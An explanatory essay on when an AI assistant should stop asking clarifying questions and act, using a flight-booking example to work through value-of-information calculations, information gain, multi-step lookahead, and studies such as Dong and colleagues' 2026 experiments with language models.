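# Stopping rules for asking humans what they want

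## What it means to stop asking and act

A user tells an AI assistant, "Book me a flight to London." The request doesn't specify a date, budget or departure airport, or whether the user would accept a layover to save money. It is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information the assistant needs to carry it out as the user wants. The assistant can ask a question or act on its best guess. If it asks, it faces the same choice after the answer. A stopping rule determines, after each answer, whether the assistant asks again or acts.

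### The loop

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the London request as its opening example and describes each turn as a choice between clarifying and committing. The assistant starts with a belief, meaning the probabilities it gives to the different things the user might want. From past trips, it might put 70% on the cheapest flight and 30% on a direct one. It then asks a clarifying question, which is about what the request means or what the user prefers, such as "Would you pay £80 more to fly direct?" The assistant updates its probabilities based on the answer, then either asks another question or books the flight that looks best under its current belief, even if it is still far from certain.

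Choosing the best action requires a measure of how good each outcome is for the user, called utility. Suppose the flight the user wanted has a utility of 10 and the other one 4. Booking the cheapest flight straight away then has an average utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If the assistant asks first and the user answers truthfully, it books the right flight either way, for a utility of 10. The difference, 1.8, is the value of information, which is the expected gain in utility from choosing an action after an answer instead of before it. The assistant should compare this gain with the question cost, which is the time, effort and irritation that a question causes, measured in the same units as utility. If the question cost is 0.5, the assistant should ask. If it is 2, the assistant should book without asking, even though it will pick the wrong flight three times in ten.

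This calculation treats the question as if the assistant had to book right after hearing the answer. Researchers call this shortcut one-step lookahead. "Is this trip for work?" may do little to improve the booking by itself but still be worth asking, because a yes leads the assistant to the employer's travel policy.

The value of information differs from expected information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, whether or not it affects the action. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether the user likes a window or an aisle seat, and only middle seats are left. Asking would remove all of that uncertainty without changing the booking. Both measures differ from a confidence threshold, which is the level of certainty, such as 90%, at which the system stops asking. An assistant with that threshold and the 70% belief above would ask about the direct flight whether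 the question cost 0.5 or 2, unless somebody had tuned the threshold to the cost.

Many experiments on stopping rules replace the real user with a user simulator, a program that answers the questions. The simulator is usually a language model, and it often answers from a hidden list of wants, such as an aisle seat, a price under £200 and getting home by Friday. Unlike real users, it does not get bored and generally has an answer ready.

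### Who pays for a wrong stop

An assistant can stop asking too late or too soon. Over-asking means asking questions that don't help enough to justify the interruption. It burdens the user immediately and on every request, even when the assistant's first guess would have been right. Under-asking means acting when a question would have been worth asking. This usually harms the user too, but later, and it may also affect other people, such as an employer who reimburses a wrongly booked flight or a colleague who waits at the wrong airport.

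A needless question is also easier to spot than a missing one, which goes unseen until somebody notices the wrong ticket. Users may be slower to notice the mistake, or to speak up, than they would be with a human travel agent. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) reviews research on ordinary talk in which people stop to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. It also cites an experiment in which people were less likely to start a repair when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. People can guess a good deal when talking to each other because they correct misunderstandings easily and often, but an assistant that guesses as freely may not get those corrections.

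### Four things to ask a person for

The flight could give rise to questions that look alike on the screen and end for quite different reasons.

The question "Which London airport?" clarifies a booking request. The answer is for that booking, so the system should stop asking when resolving its remaining doubts would not change the booking, or would not improve it enough to justify another question.

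An assistant might instead show two itineraries and ask which one the user would take. The choice reveals a preference, in this case how much the user would pay to save time. Because the answer is also useful for later trips, it can make sense to ask a few more questions than today's booking alone would justify. The natural point to stop is when the assistant can predict the user's choices among the options likely to come up.

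A developer building a travel assistant may ask people to label training data by going through old requests and marking which flight suited each one. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the system chooses which examples a person should label, typically the ones it is least sure about. The labeller need not be the traveller, and no traveller is waiting for a ticket during the labelling. The labels improve the model for future users. Asking stops when new labels no longer improve the model enough or the budget runs out.

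Finally, "May I charge £412 to your card?" asks for permission. The assistant may be 99% sure of the answer and still have to ask, because it needs authority, not just a confident prediction. Asking ends with a standing grant ("anything under £500 is fine") or with somebody's decision to take the person out of that step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default under which users of the coding agent approved each command and file change, and reports that over time they stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts, and the company has made a mode without manual review of each action the default on several of its plans. The 97% is hard to interpret by itself because most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic grants, so careful reviewers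 would have approved nearly all of them too. But a prompt that people approve out of habit protects nobody, which is a reason to ask for permission rarely enough that people still read the request.

### Why the assistant does not know

Whether another question will help depends on where the doubt comes from. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a test of whether language models can pick the right question, separates two cases that people often confuse. In the first, a request has several readings, each of which the assistant could carry out. For example, a request for a flight to "London" might mean the city in England or the one in Ontario. In the second, a request has only one reading but lacks a fact needed to answer it. The paper's example is a sum in which Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the assistant must say how many she has now. However carefully the assistant reads the problem,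 it can't answer until someone supplies the starting number.

When a problem is missing facts, the point at which to stop asking can be exact. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the QuestBench approach to problems that lack several facts. The system has asked enough once every remaining possibility gives the same answer. In a guessing game where the animal is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, a yes to "Does it have gills?" may settle the answer, while a no leaves three animals and requires at least one more question. The number of questions needed therefore depends on the answers. The stopping point is less exact when booking travel, because an assistant with no date could still book tomorrow's first seat at any price. The date counts as missing only because the user would care about it.

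The third case is a user who has not yet formed a preference. An occasional flyer may never have thought about whether they want a fare that allows changes for a fee or one that allows none. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of hiking boots, where somebody who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, cannot say how much of it they want. The paper sorts product features by what a person needs before having a view. A question is enough for price or size, but people need to see examples of some features and have others explained.

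To test this, they asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and gave each of them one question about each of ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could answer, or ask for examples or an explanation. None of them answered all ten questions unaided. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples they had asked for, and in 75% after an explanation. The study is small, and it counted any written preference as success, so the results don't distinguish considered views from answers typed to get to the next screen. They do show that people often get stuck on a plain question and that something other than a second question helps them answer.

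The same researchers built a shopping test around simulated users of this kind. With every preference given at the start, the model claude-sonnet-4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to talk to the simulated users for up to five turns, and they then chose from its recommendations, the figure was 27.6%. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because the researchers programmed these users to lack most of their preferences until the assistant gave the right kind of help. The test measures how badly assistants cope if real people are like these users, but only studies of people can show whether they are.

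In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list everything relevant to choosing a business school, a decision they had recently made. The 62 whose forms were usable listed 7.4 objectives on average. Shown a master list of 28, they ticked 13.6 as relevant, including 7.6 they had not thought of themselves. Ticking a box is easy, so some of the extra objectives may not have mattered much to them. But 71% of the students had missed at least one of the objectives they then ranked in their own top five. They had preferences that they failed to bring to mind. An assistant that asks "Anything else?" and stops at "No, that's all" would have stopped too early with most of them. Showing them a list seems more likely to help than asking "Are you sure?"

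A more radical possibility is that asking about a preference helps create it. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews experiments with pairs of gambles, one offering a good chance of a modest win and the other a small chance of a large one. In one study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players chose the two gambles about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safer gamble set a higher selling price on the risky one, so their ranking depended on whether they were asked to choose or to set a price. Economists who tried to discredit the result kept reproducing it.

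If the wording of a question produces the answer, more questions may make things worse. The loop assumes that the user already has a definite preference and that each answer brings the assistant's belief closer to it. But an assistant can ask ten questions in the same style, get ten consistent replies and become very confident in a conclusion that a different style of question would have reversed. Slovic also reports the best evidence on the other side, from two later sets of experiments that eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So preferences can settle, but a short chat about flights offers little of the repetition, feedback or penalties present in those markets. A traveller who flies every week may already have had the repetition and feedback.

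### Where the idea comes from

The practice of deciding after each observation whether to take another goes back to weapons testing in the Second World War. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) recounts its origin from the recollections of W. Allen Wallis, who ran a group of statisticians at Columbia University. Testing new ordnance took thousands of rounds, and an officer pointed out to Wallis that an experienced person could sometimes tell the result after a few hundred. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman took the problem to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who expected little from it but found a solution within days. In Wald's method, sequential analysis, the tester compares after every round how probable the results so far would be under each of two hypotheses, and continues only while the ratio stays between two limits, set according to the risks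 of error the tester will accept. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) presented it as a rule for gathering cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test between two simple hypotheses with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) then treated the general problem, with several possible actions and penalties for choosing badly and for each further observation. The ask-or-act loop is the same problem with a user's answers as the observations.

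### The rules and what divides them

The rules now on offer for assistants differ in what they tell the system to watch:

- Compare the worth of the next question with its cost, and act when no question is worth asking.
- Ask until confidence passes a threshold, or until further answers stop changing what the system would do.
- Fix a limit on the number of questions in advance.
- Act first, show the user the result and take corrections.
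- Go on asking, even at high confidence, where a mistake cannot be undone.
- Train a model on conversations so that it learns when to stop, with no explicit rule.

Much of the disagreement between them depends on three matters of fact. One is how much of a burden questions are. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, much as the statisticians of 1949 did in their detailed results, and say that modelling the real burden on people is an open problem. If the tenth question annoys people far more than the first, a low fixed limit on questions looks better than it does under that assumption.

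Another question is whether systems can detect that they lack information. In logic problems with two missing facts, Huang and colleagues found that models underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Confidence thresholds and value calculations both depend on the system's own beliefs, so either can fail when the system has not detected a gap.

The last is how much answers help, which depends heavily on the setting. In the guessing games that Dong and colleagues used, a system that asked nothing was almost never right. Huang and colleagues report that on a medical test called MediQ, a mid-sized model got roughly 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete description alone, so asking questions could improve its accuracy much less.

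## Stopping when the next question costs more than it is worth

Comparing a question's worth with its cost requires valuing the answer. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, worked out how to do this in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He argued that the value of information depends on both probabilities and economic stakes, and that one can calculate the value of removing all or part of any uncertainty. In his example, which *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* (2016) retells, a construction company is bidding for a government contract that goes to the lowest sealed bid, and must decide how much to pay a spy to learn the lowest competing bid.

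For example, suppose the work would cost the company £9 million, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be £10 million or £12 million. Without the spy, the company's best bid is just under £12 million, which wins half the time and makes £1.5 million on average. A bid just under £10 million would always win, but would make only £1 million. With the spy's report, the company can just undercut the actual lowest bid, making £1 million half the time and £3 million the other half, or £2 million on average. The report is therefore worth £0.5 million, and the company should pay no more than that for it. If the company had already submitted its bid, the report would be worth nothing because it could no longer affect the bid.

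### The value of an answer

The same calculation works for a clarifying question. Write b for the system's belief and U(a, w) for the utility of action a when the user wants w. If the system has to act now, the best it can do on average is

V(b) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ b(w) × U(a, w)

where the sum runs over everything the user might want. Now suppose the system asks question q first. Each possible answer r has a probability P(r) and leads to an updated belief bᵣ, under which the best action is worth V(bᵣ). The expected utility after an answer is the average of these values, and the value of information (VoI) is what the average adds to acting now:

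VoI(q) = Σ P(r) × V(bᵣ) − V(b)

The stopping rule is to act as soon as no available question has a value of information (VoI) above its cost. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) defines VoI the same way for product recommender systems, uses it to choose questions, and suggests it as a test for when to stop asking.

A free question never has negative VoI if the system has the same options afterwards. The system could take the action that looks best now, whatever the user answers. That plan is worth V(b), because the updated beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is, average to the original belief. The system can also switch if an answer makes another action look better, so on average it does at least as well as the plan. If no answer would make it switch, the question is worth zero.

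The assistant's options can change while it waits for a reply. For example, the last cheap seat may sell, and the expected loss from that belongs in the question cost. The argument also relies on the assumption that asking doesn't change the user's preferences, which the gambling experiments that Slovic reviews give some reason to doubt.

### Booking the flight

In the London booking example, there is a 70% chance that the user wants the cheapest flight and a 30% chance that they want a direct one. The right flight is now worth 100 and the wrong one 40, and each question subtracts 5 from that value. The user's answers are right only 90% of the time, because people misread fares and tap the wrong button. The errors are independent, so a mistake on one question doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely.

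Booking the cheap flight now is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. If the assistant asks, there is a 66% chance that the user says "cheap" (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). That answer raises the assistant's belief that the user wants the cheap flight to 95%, and booking it is then worth 97.3. There is a 34% chance that the user says "direct", which raises the belief that the user wants the direct flight to 79% and makes booking that one worth 87.6. The weighted average is 94. A shorter calculation gives the same result, because the assistant will follow the answer in both cases and the answer is right nine times in ten: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. The VoI is 94 − 82 = 12, well above the cost of 5, so the assistant should ask.

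If the first reply is "cheap", a second answer of "direct" would return the belief to 70/30, which still favours the cheap flight. No answer can change the booking, so the VoI is zero and the assistant stops. If the first reply is "direct", a second answer of "cheap" would change the booking. Following the second answer is again worth 94, compared with 87.6 for booking the direct flight at once, so the VoI is about 6.4. This is slightly more than the question costs, so the assistant asks again.

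| Answers so far | Belief in the cheap flight | Worth of acting now | VoI of one more question | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 82 | 12 | Ask |
| "Cheap" | 95% | 97.3 | 0 | Book cheap |
| "Direct" | 21% | 87.6 | 6.4 | Ask |
| "Direct", "direct" | 3% | 98.3 | 0 | Book direct |
| "Direct", "cheap" | 70% | 82 | 12 | Ask |

The assistant needs one reply to confirm what it already expected and two to overturn it. The policy asks about 1.5 questions per booking and finds the right flight 96% of the time. After subtracting question costs, it is worth 90.2, compared with 82 for never asking and 89 for always asking exactly once.

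The last row of the table shows a 9% chance that the first two answers cancel out, leaving the assistant where it began, and this can happen again. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, study the same problem in programs that simulate possible moves before choosing one, where each simulation has a cost and may change the choice. They show that the best policy can continue indefinitely in an unlucky case, but that the average number of steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. Perfect information about the flight would be worth 100 − 82 = 18, so the average cannot exceed 3.6 questions.

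The main argument for this approach is that it accounts for the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If the wrong flight were worth 90 instead of 40, the assistant would be just as unsure, but the VoI of the first question would drop from 12 to 2, so it should book without asking. The calculation can also cover later decisions. A question that cost 15 would not be worth asking for one trip, but it would be for two trips that depended on the same preference, because the answer would then be worth 24.

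The second question is worth less if the user's errors are not independent. Somebody who has misunderstood what "direct" means will probably give the same wrong answer twice. If the second answer always repeats the first, asking again is worth nothing and the assistant should book after one reply.

### Acting, asking or leaving the user alone

An assistant that looks for chances to help unasked can also do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that examined each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The researchers first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled one in.

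Horvitz gives each of these options two utilities, one for when the user wants the service and one for when the user doesn't. The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, and the system picks the option whose line is highest at the current probability. Suppose that filling in an appointment is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0.2 if not, that doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants the appointment filled in and 1 if not, and that asking is worth 0.8 either way. Then the system should do nothing when the probability is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 75%, and fill in the appointment when it is above 75%.

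The 0.8 is the value of the best outcome minus 0.2 for the burden of asking, assuming the user answers truthfully. If a greater burden lowers the value of asking to 0.7, the range in which the system should ask shrinks to between 37.5% and 62.5%. At 0.6 the range disappears, and guessing is at least as good as asking, however unsure the system is.

These utilities change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone absorbed in another task, so the system should be surer before opening one. LookOut came with default utilities that users could change, and they could also set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set by hand still implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake is, though the user doesn't have to state it.

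LookOut was also designed to make badly judged questions less disruptive. It waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because users wanted more time with them before accepting, and if nobody replied it apologised and disappeared. Horvitz reports data on this timing but no trial comparing the thresholds with a simpler rule, so the paper is better evidence that the approach is practical than that it beats the alternatives.

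### Where the numbers come from

The probabilities and utilities in these sums are not known in advance. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) argue in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* that earlier users can supply a starting belief about the next one. They tested this on prenatal diagnosis, where a woman has to weigh the risk that a test causes a miscarriage against the chance of having a child with Down's syndrome. From the recorded preferences of 51 pregnant women, they used four fifths to estimate how preferences vary and simulated the questioning of the rest, rotating the groups so that every woman's preferences served as a test.

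Each question offered a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The program always asked the question with the highest VoI. It estimated how much the woman would lose, on average, if it gave its current recommendation instead of the one it would give if it knew her preferences perfectly, and it stopped when this expected loss fell below a fixed threshold.

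The model had 108 possible outcomes, but the program needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, or 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter threshold. The average loss at the looser threshold was between 0.01 and 0.04, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, but the worst single case lost 0.28, far more than the average. The sample is small. Recorded preferences also supplied the answers, so the test left out the fatigue and inconsistency that the researchers describe as serious problems in such interviews.

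A poor starting belief is a deeper problem than a poor estimate of utility, because the system uses that belief to decide whether to check it. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure the user wants the cheap flight, when it should be 70% sure. Even if the user answered "direct", it would still be 92% sure, so it calculates that asking has no value and books the cheap flight straight away. It gets 82 on average, when asking would have got it about 90. The calculation cannot reveal this mistake, which is a particular worry when the probabilities come from a language model.

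### Information that changes nothing

Some systems instead rank questions by expected information gain, usually measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from seeing the result of a fair coin toss. The first question about the flight has an expected information gain of 0.46 bits. Asking about window or aisle seats when only middle seats are left would have an expected gain of 0.53 bits if the answers were equally reliable, but its VoI is zero. An assistant that ranked questions by information gain would ask about the seat first. After the user has said "cheap", asking about the flight again would be expected to bring another 0.11 bits, although no reply could change the booking.

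Vendrov and colleagues make the same criticism of information gain in recommendation systems, where often only a small part of what a system could learn about a user affects its recommendations. They grant that information gain is often easier to compute.

Information gain has a better defence than convenience. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, published in the *American Economic Review*, counts a measure of information as valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Information gain in bits passes this test because it equals the VoI for a forecaster who has to state probabilities for what the user wants and whose score is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. It therefore suits a system that is learning a person's preferences for many later uses and can't yet tell which will matter. It is a poor guide for a system that has only one decision to make,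 such as which flight to book.

Robots that learn how somebody wants them to move are closer to the forecaster's position. In *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a robot shows a person two movements, asks which is better, and learns from the choices how much the person cares about things like speed and distance from obstacles. An older method could produce questions that nobody can answer, such as whether an arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Choosing questions by information gain avoids most of these, because it counts only the uncertainty about the answer that comes from the robot's ignorance of the person's preferences, not from the person's inability to choose. People in the study found the questions chosen by information gain easier.

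Bıyık and colleagues then subtract a cost from each question's information gain, and prove that the robot should stop if and only if the best available question scores below zero. The proof relies on diminishing returns. Each answer depends only on the person's preferences and on chance, so several answers together can't be expected to reveal more than the sum of what each would reveal alone. As long as the cost of a question doesn't fall over time, a series of questions can't be worth asking if the best single question isn't, so the robot loses nothing by considering only the next one.

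The guarantee is slightly weaker than it looks, because the proof compares stopping only with asking a fixed number of further questions. A plan that can stop early may do better. If each question in the flight example carries a penalty of 0.12 bits, then by the theorem the questioning should end after one "cheap", because the next question brings only 0.106 bits. But there is a 14% chance that the next answer is "direct", which would return the belief to 70/30, where a further question brings 0.46 bits. Asking once more, and continuing only if the answer is "direct", beats stopping by about 0.03 bits. That is too little to matter to anybody using a robot, but it means the rule is not optimal among all possible plans.

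The researchers tested the rule in four simulated settings, including a car in traffic and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. They had to choose a constant in the cost formula. For each of 100 simulated users, they found the constant that would have ended the questions at about the point where the robot's estimate of the user's preferences levelled off, and then they averaged these constants. With that average, the robot stopped close to the point where the total of information minus cost was highest for 100 other simulated users in all four settings.

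This shows that a constant tuned on one group of simulated users works for another, but not that it reflects the burden a question places on a person. Information is measured in bits, while the burden is measured in minutes or irritation, and the theorem gives no way to convert between them. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a choice between two options carries at most one bit. Setting the constant at 1.1 bits would therefore rule out every such question, while setting it at 0.01 could keep a user answering for a long time. VoI also needs a conversion, but an easier one, since most travellers have some idea whether two minutes of questions would be worth a £50 saving.

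The 2019 experiments with real people did not test the stopping rule, because each participant answered a fixed set of 30 questions. Fifteen participants judged simulated movements and 12 judged a physical robot.

### When no single question is worth asking

Every VoI calculation so far assumes that the system acts right after the next answer. In the flight example, this one-step lookahead does no harm at a question cost of 5, but it does at a cost of 1. After a first reply of "cheap", a second question still has a VoI of zero, so the assistant stops. But if the reply to that second question were "direct", a third question would be worth asking. When the calculation includes that possible third question, asking again is worth about 0.9 more than stopping, even after subtracting the cost of all the questions.

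In other cases one-step lookahead fails completely. Suppose the user and a colleague are flying to London, and the assistant has to order one shared car from the airport if they arrive together or two taxis if they don't. Each is equally likely to want the morning or the evening flight, independently of the other. The right order is worth 100, the wrong one 40, a question costs 5, and both people answer truthfully.

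Ordering now is worth 70, because either order is right half the time. If the assistant learns that the user wants the morning flight, the colleague is still equally likely to choose either, so ordering is still worth 70. The same goes for asking only the colleague. Each question alone has a VoI of zero, so the assistant never starts asking. The two answers together would show which order is right, raising the value from 70 to 100 for a cost of 10.

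The trap can also occur when the odds are not exactly fifty-fifty. If each traveller has a 60% chance of wanting the morning flight, one question alone has a VoI of 4.8, just below its cost, while the two questions together have a VoI of 28.8.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives a larger example with six outcomes in a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes and dislikes the rest, but the system doesn't know which two. For each neighbouring pair, one action is a gamble that produces either outcome with equal chance. A seventh action produces a safe outcome worth about 0.75. If the system learns that the user likes one particular outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the best gamble is worth only about 0.73. No single answer can make a gamble better than the safe action, so a system with one-step lookahead takes the safe action without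 asking anything. A short series of questions at 0.02 each would usually identify the right pair, and the gamble on that pair is worth about 0.95.

These examples are artificial, but something similar happens in more realistic ones. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) simulated customers choosing a rental car described by 26 variables, with about 62 billion possible combinations. After 20 to 30 questions on average, the one-step VoI of every remaining question had fallen to zero. No single answer would change the recommended car, but that car might still not be the best one for the customer. Whenever this happened, they asked randomly chosen questions instead, and after 50 questions the error had fallen by at least half. The simulation didn't account for the annoyance of answering 50 questions, which real customers would surely feel.

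Hay and colleagues prove that one-step lookahead never continues when the best possible policy would stop, as long as the probabilities and costs are right. It may stop too early, however, because changing a decision often takes more than one piece of evidence. They also show that stopping is correct if one-step lookahead favours it now and after every possible series of further answers. The airport transport example fails this condition, because once the assistant knows the user's flight, the question to the colleague is worth 30.

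An assistant that measured information would avoid this trap, because each traveller's answer provides a full bit. But it would avoid the trap by ignoring how the answers will be used, so it would also ask both travellers about window seats, whether or not seating matters to the decision.

### Looking further ahead

The full solution is to plan the whole conversation. Boutilier treats it as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the system cannot see the true state (here, what the user wants) and has to work from a belief about it. Leaving out a discount for later rewards, the value of a belief is then

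V*(b) = the larger of V(b) and the highest value, over all questions q, of Σ P(r) × V*(bᵣ) − c(q)

where c(q) is the cost of the question. The system stops when V(b), the value of acting now, is the larger. One-step lookahead uses the same formula with V in place of V* on the right-hand side. With V* there, a question gets credit for the better questions it makes possible.

V* is hard to compute because it depends on itself and on every belief the system might come to hold. For a problem with four outcomes and six possible decisions, Boutilier's main computation took about 3.3 hours on a desktop computer of the time. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, the reported time per step works out at about 38 hours. This computation runs once, before any user arrives, and choosing a question afterwards took a few hundredths of a second. Computers are much faster now, but computing time still grows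 quickly with the size of the problem. The result was also only approximate. Although the method was meant to prevent asking too little, the program sometimes looped, asked nonsensical questions or kept asking when it already had enough information to decide.

Looking only a few steps ahead is a remedy that takes less computation. With 20 yes/no questions to choose from and repeats allowed, looking one step ahead means evaluating 40 question-and-answer combinations. Looking three steps ahead means evaluating 64,000, and five steps about 100 million.

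The system can also put a value on sets of questions, treating "Which flight do you want, and which does your colleague want?" as a single query with a cost of 10. Twenty questions make more than a million possible sets but only 190 pairs, and checking the pairs would be enough to solve the transport problem. Asking two questions together also interrupts the user once instead of twice. However, the user then answers the second question even when the first answer has made it pointless, as a reply of "cheap" did in the flight example.

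Even one-step lookahead can take a lot of computation when there are many possible questions. A shop with a million products could ask a customer to compare any of about 500 billion pairs. Vendrov and colleagues avoid searching through every pair by adjusting the features of imaginary products until the comparison between them is as valuable as possible, then substituting the nearest real ones.

The system can often avoid most of this work by first checking the value of perfect information, which is essentially the expected loss that Chajewska and colleagues used for stopping. If knowing everything about the user's wishes would be worth less than the cost of the least costly question, no series of questions can be worth asking. In the flight example, perfect information is worth 2.7 after one "cheap" answer. If a question costs 5, the assistant can safely book. If it costs 1, the assistant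 can't yet tell and has to look further ahead. In the transport example, perfect information is worth 30, so the system has good reason to try pairs of questions before giving up.

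## Estimating a question's worth with a language model

To calculate the value of a question, a system needs a list of what the user might want, a probability for each item and a prediction of how the user would answer. Chajewska and colleagues could use the recorded preferences of earlier patients, but an assistant that takes requests in ordinary language has no such records for most of them. Two methods published in 2026 get the numbers from a language model instead.

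People may already do a rough version of this calculation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask a clarifying question when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could do if fully informed. It tests this idea in two experiments.

### From a conversation to a number

On each turn, the method of Dong and colleagues goes through five steps:

1. The model states a probability for each thing the user might want. For flights it does this one feature at a time, for example 60% that the user prefers a lower price, 5% a higher one and 35% that price doesn't matter.
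2. The model proposes a few closed questions, which the user can answer with yes or no or by picking from a list. In the guessing games it proposes five.
3. For each question, the model predicts what a user with each possible want would answer. Combined with the probabilities from step 1, this shows how likely each answer is.
4. For each possible answer, the program adds the question and the imagined answer to the conversation and has the model state its probabilities again. It then works out how good the best action would be under those new probabilities.
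5. The program works out each question's VoI from these results and subtracts the question cost. It asks the question with the highest net value if that is above zero, and otherwise acts.

The loop repeats after each real answer, up to a maximum number of questions. Closed questions keep the work manageable because a yes/no question requires only two simulated conversations.

### Guessing games, flights and shopping

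Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In an animal game, the system had to identify one of 100 animals with yes/no questions, and a correct guess was worth 1. A medical version, based on real conversations between doctors and patients, had 15 possible diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In the flight task, the system saw five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The shopping task used WebShop, a simulated online shop, with requests that lacked details such as colour and size because these had been removed.

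The researchers compared the method with four alternatives: acting at once, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. For the fixed number and the threshold, they tried several settings and compared the method with the best one, which gave those two alternatives an advantage.

On the flight task, GPT-4.1 with the VoI method scored 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions. Always asking four questions gave the same score, while the best confidence threshold scored 0.24 with 2.8 questions. On the shopping task, the method tied with a 90% confidence threshold when the penalty per question was 0.01.

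The researchers also ran the two guessing games on Gemini, varying the penalty per question. The scores work out as the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so a perfect player who needed no questions would score 20.

| Cost per question | Best tuned baseline | Its score | VoI method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
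| 0.05 | Always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The best baseline changes as the cost rises, so somebody has to retune thresholds and fixed limits for each cost. This is the main argument against them. The VoI method needed no such tuning and still won at the three lower costs. Dong and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions across all their experiments. They seem to count narrow losses as matches, since their tables show three small losses besides the two above. For example, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, the method scored 14.14 on the guessing games, while always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40.

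The researchers chose two games to illustrate how the method responds to stakes. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 in both games. In the animal game, the VoI method stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although the model was only 55% confident. With a 90% confidence threshold, it would have continued until the 17th question. In the medical game, the model reached 90% confidence in the wrong disease after nine questions. The VoI method asked four more questions and changed the diagnosis.

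### When the model expects too much of an answer

At a cost of 0.20, the method did worse than asking nothing. The rule asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost, so with accurate estimates this could happen only by bad luck. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated what its questions were worth. The loss at 0.10 is weaker evidence of overestimation, because a well-tuned threshold can beat one-step lookahead even when all the estimates are right.

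The error can be large. In the alpaca game, the method estimated the value of asking at 0.26 around the first question, meaning that a single answer would raise the chance of guessing the animal by 26 percentage points. But with 100 equally likely animals, the best guess is right 1% of the time, and a yes/no answer can at most double that, so the true value is about 0.01. In the medical game, the first estimate was 0.6, close to the 0.67 that the same arithmetic gives for 15 diseases and a reward of 10.

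GPT-4.1's overestimates probably helped it in the animal game. With accurate estimates and a penalty of 0.05 per question, one-step lookahead would have stopped before the first question and guessed at random. With its inflated estimates, GPT-4.1 asked about 11 questions per game and got 74% right. The overestimates made up for not looking further ahead, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out in other tasks. They may also explain why GPT-4.1 hardly responded to the penalty. When the penalty was five times as large, its average number of questions fell only from 11.8 to 11.5, while Gemini's fell by half.

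Dong and colleagues checked whether the model's probabilities were calibrated, meaning that options given a 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. Both models were reasonably well calibrated in the animal game and less so in the medical game, perhaps because symptoms are an unreliable sign of disease. However, the check covers only the model's top choice under its current belief. The value of a question depends on the model's belief after an answer it has not yet received, and a model with sensible current probabilities can still overestimate how informative the next answer will be.

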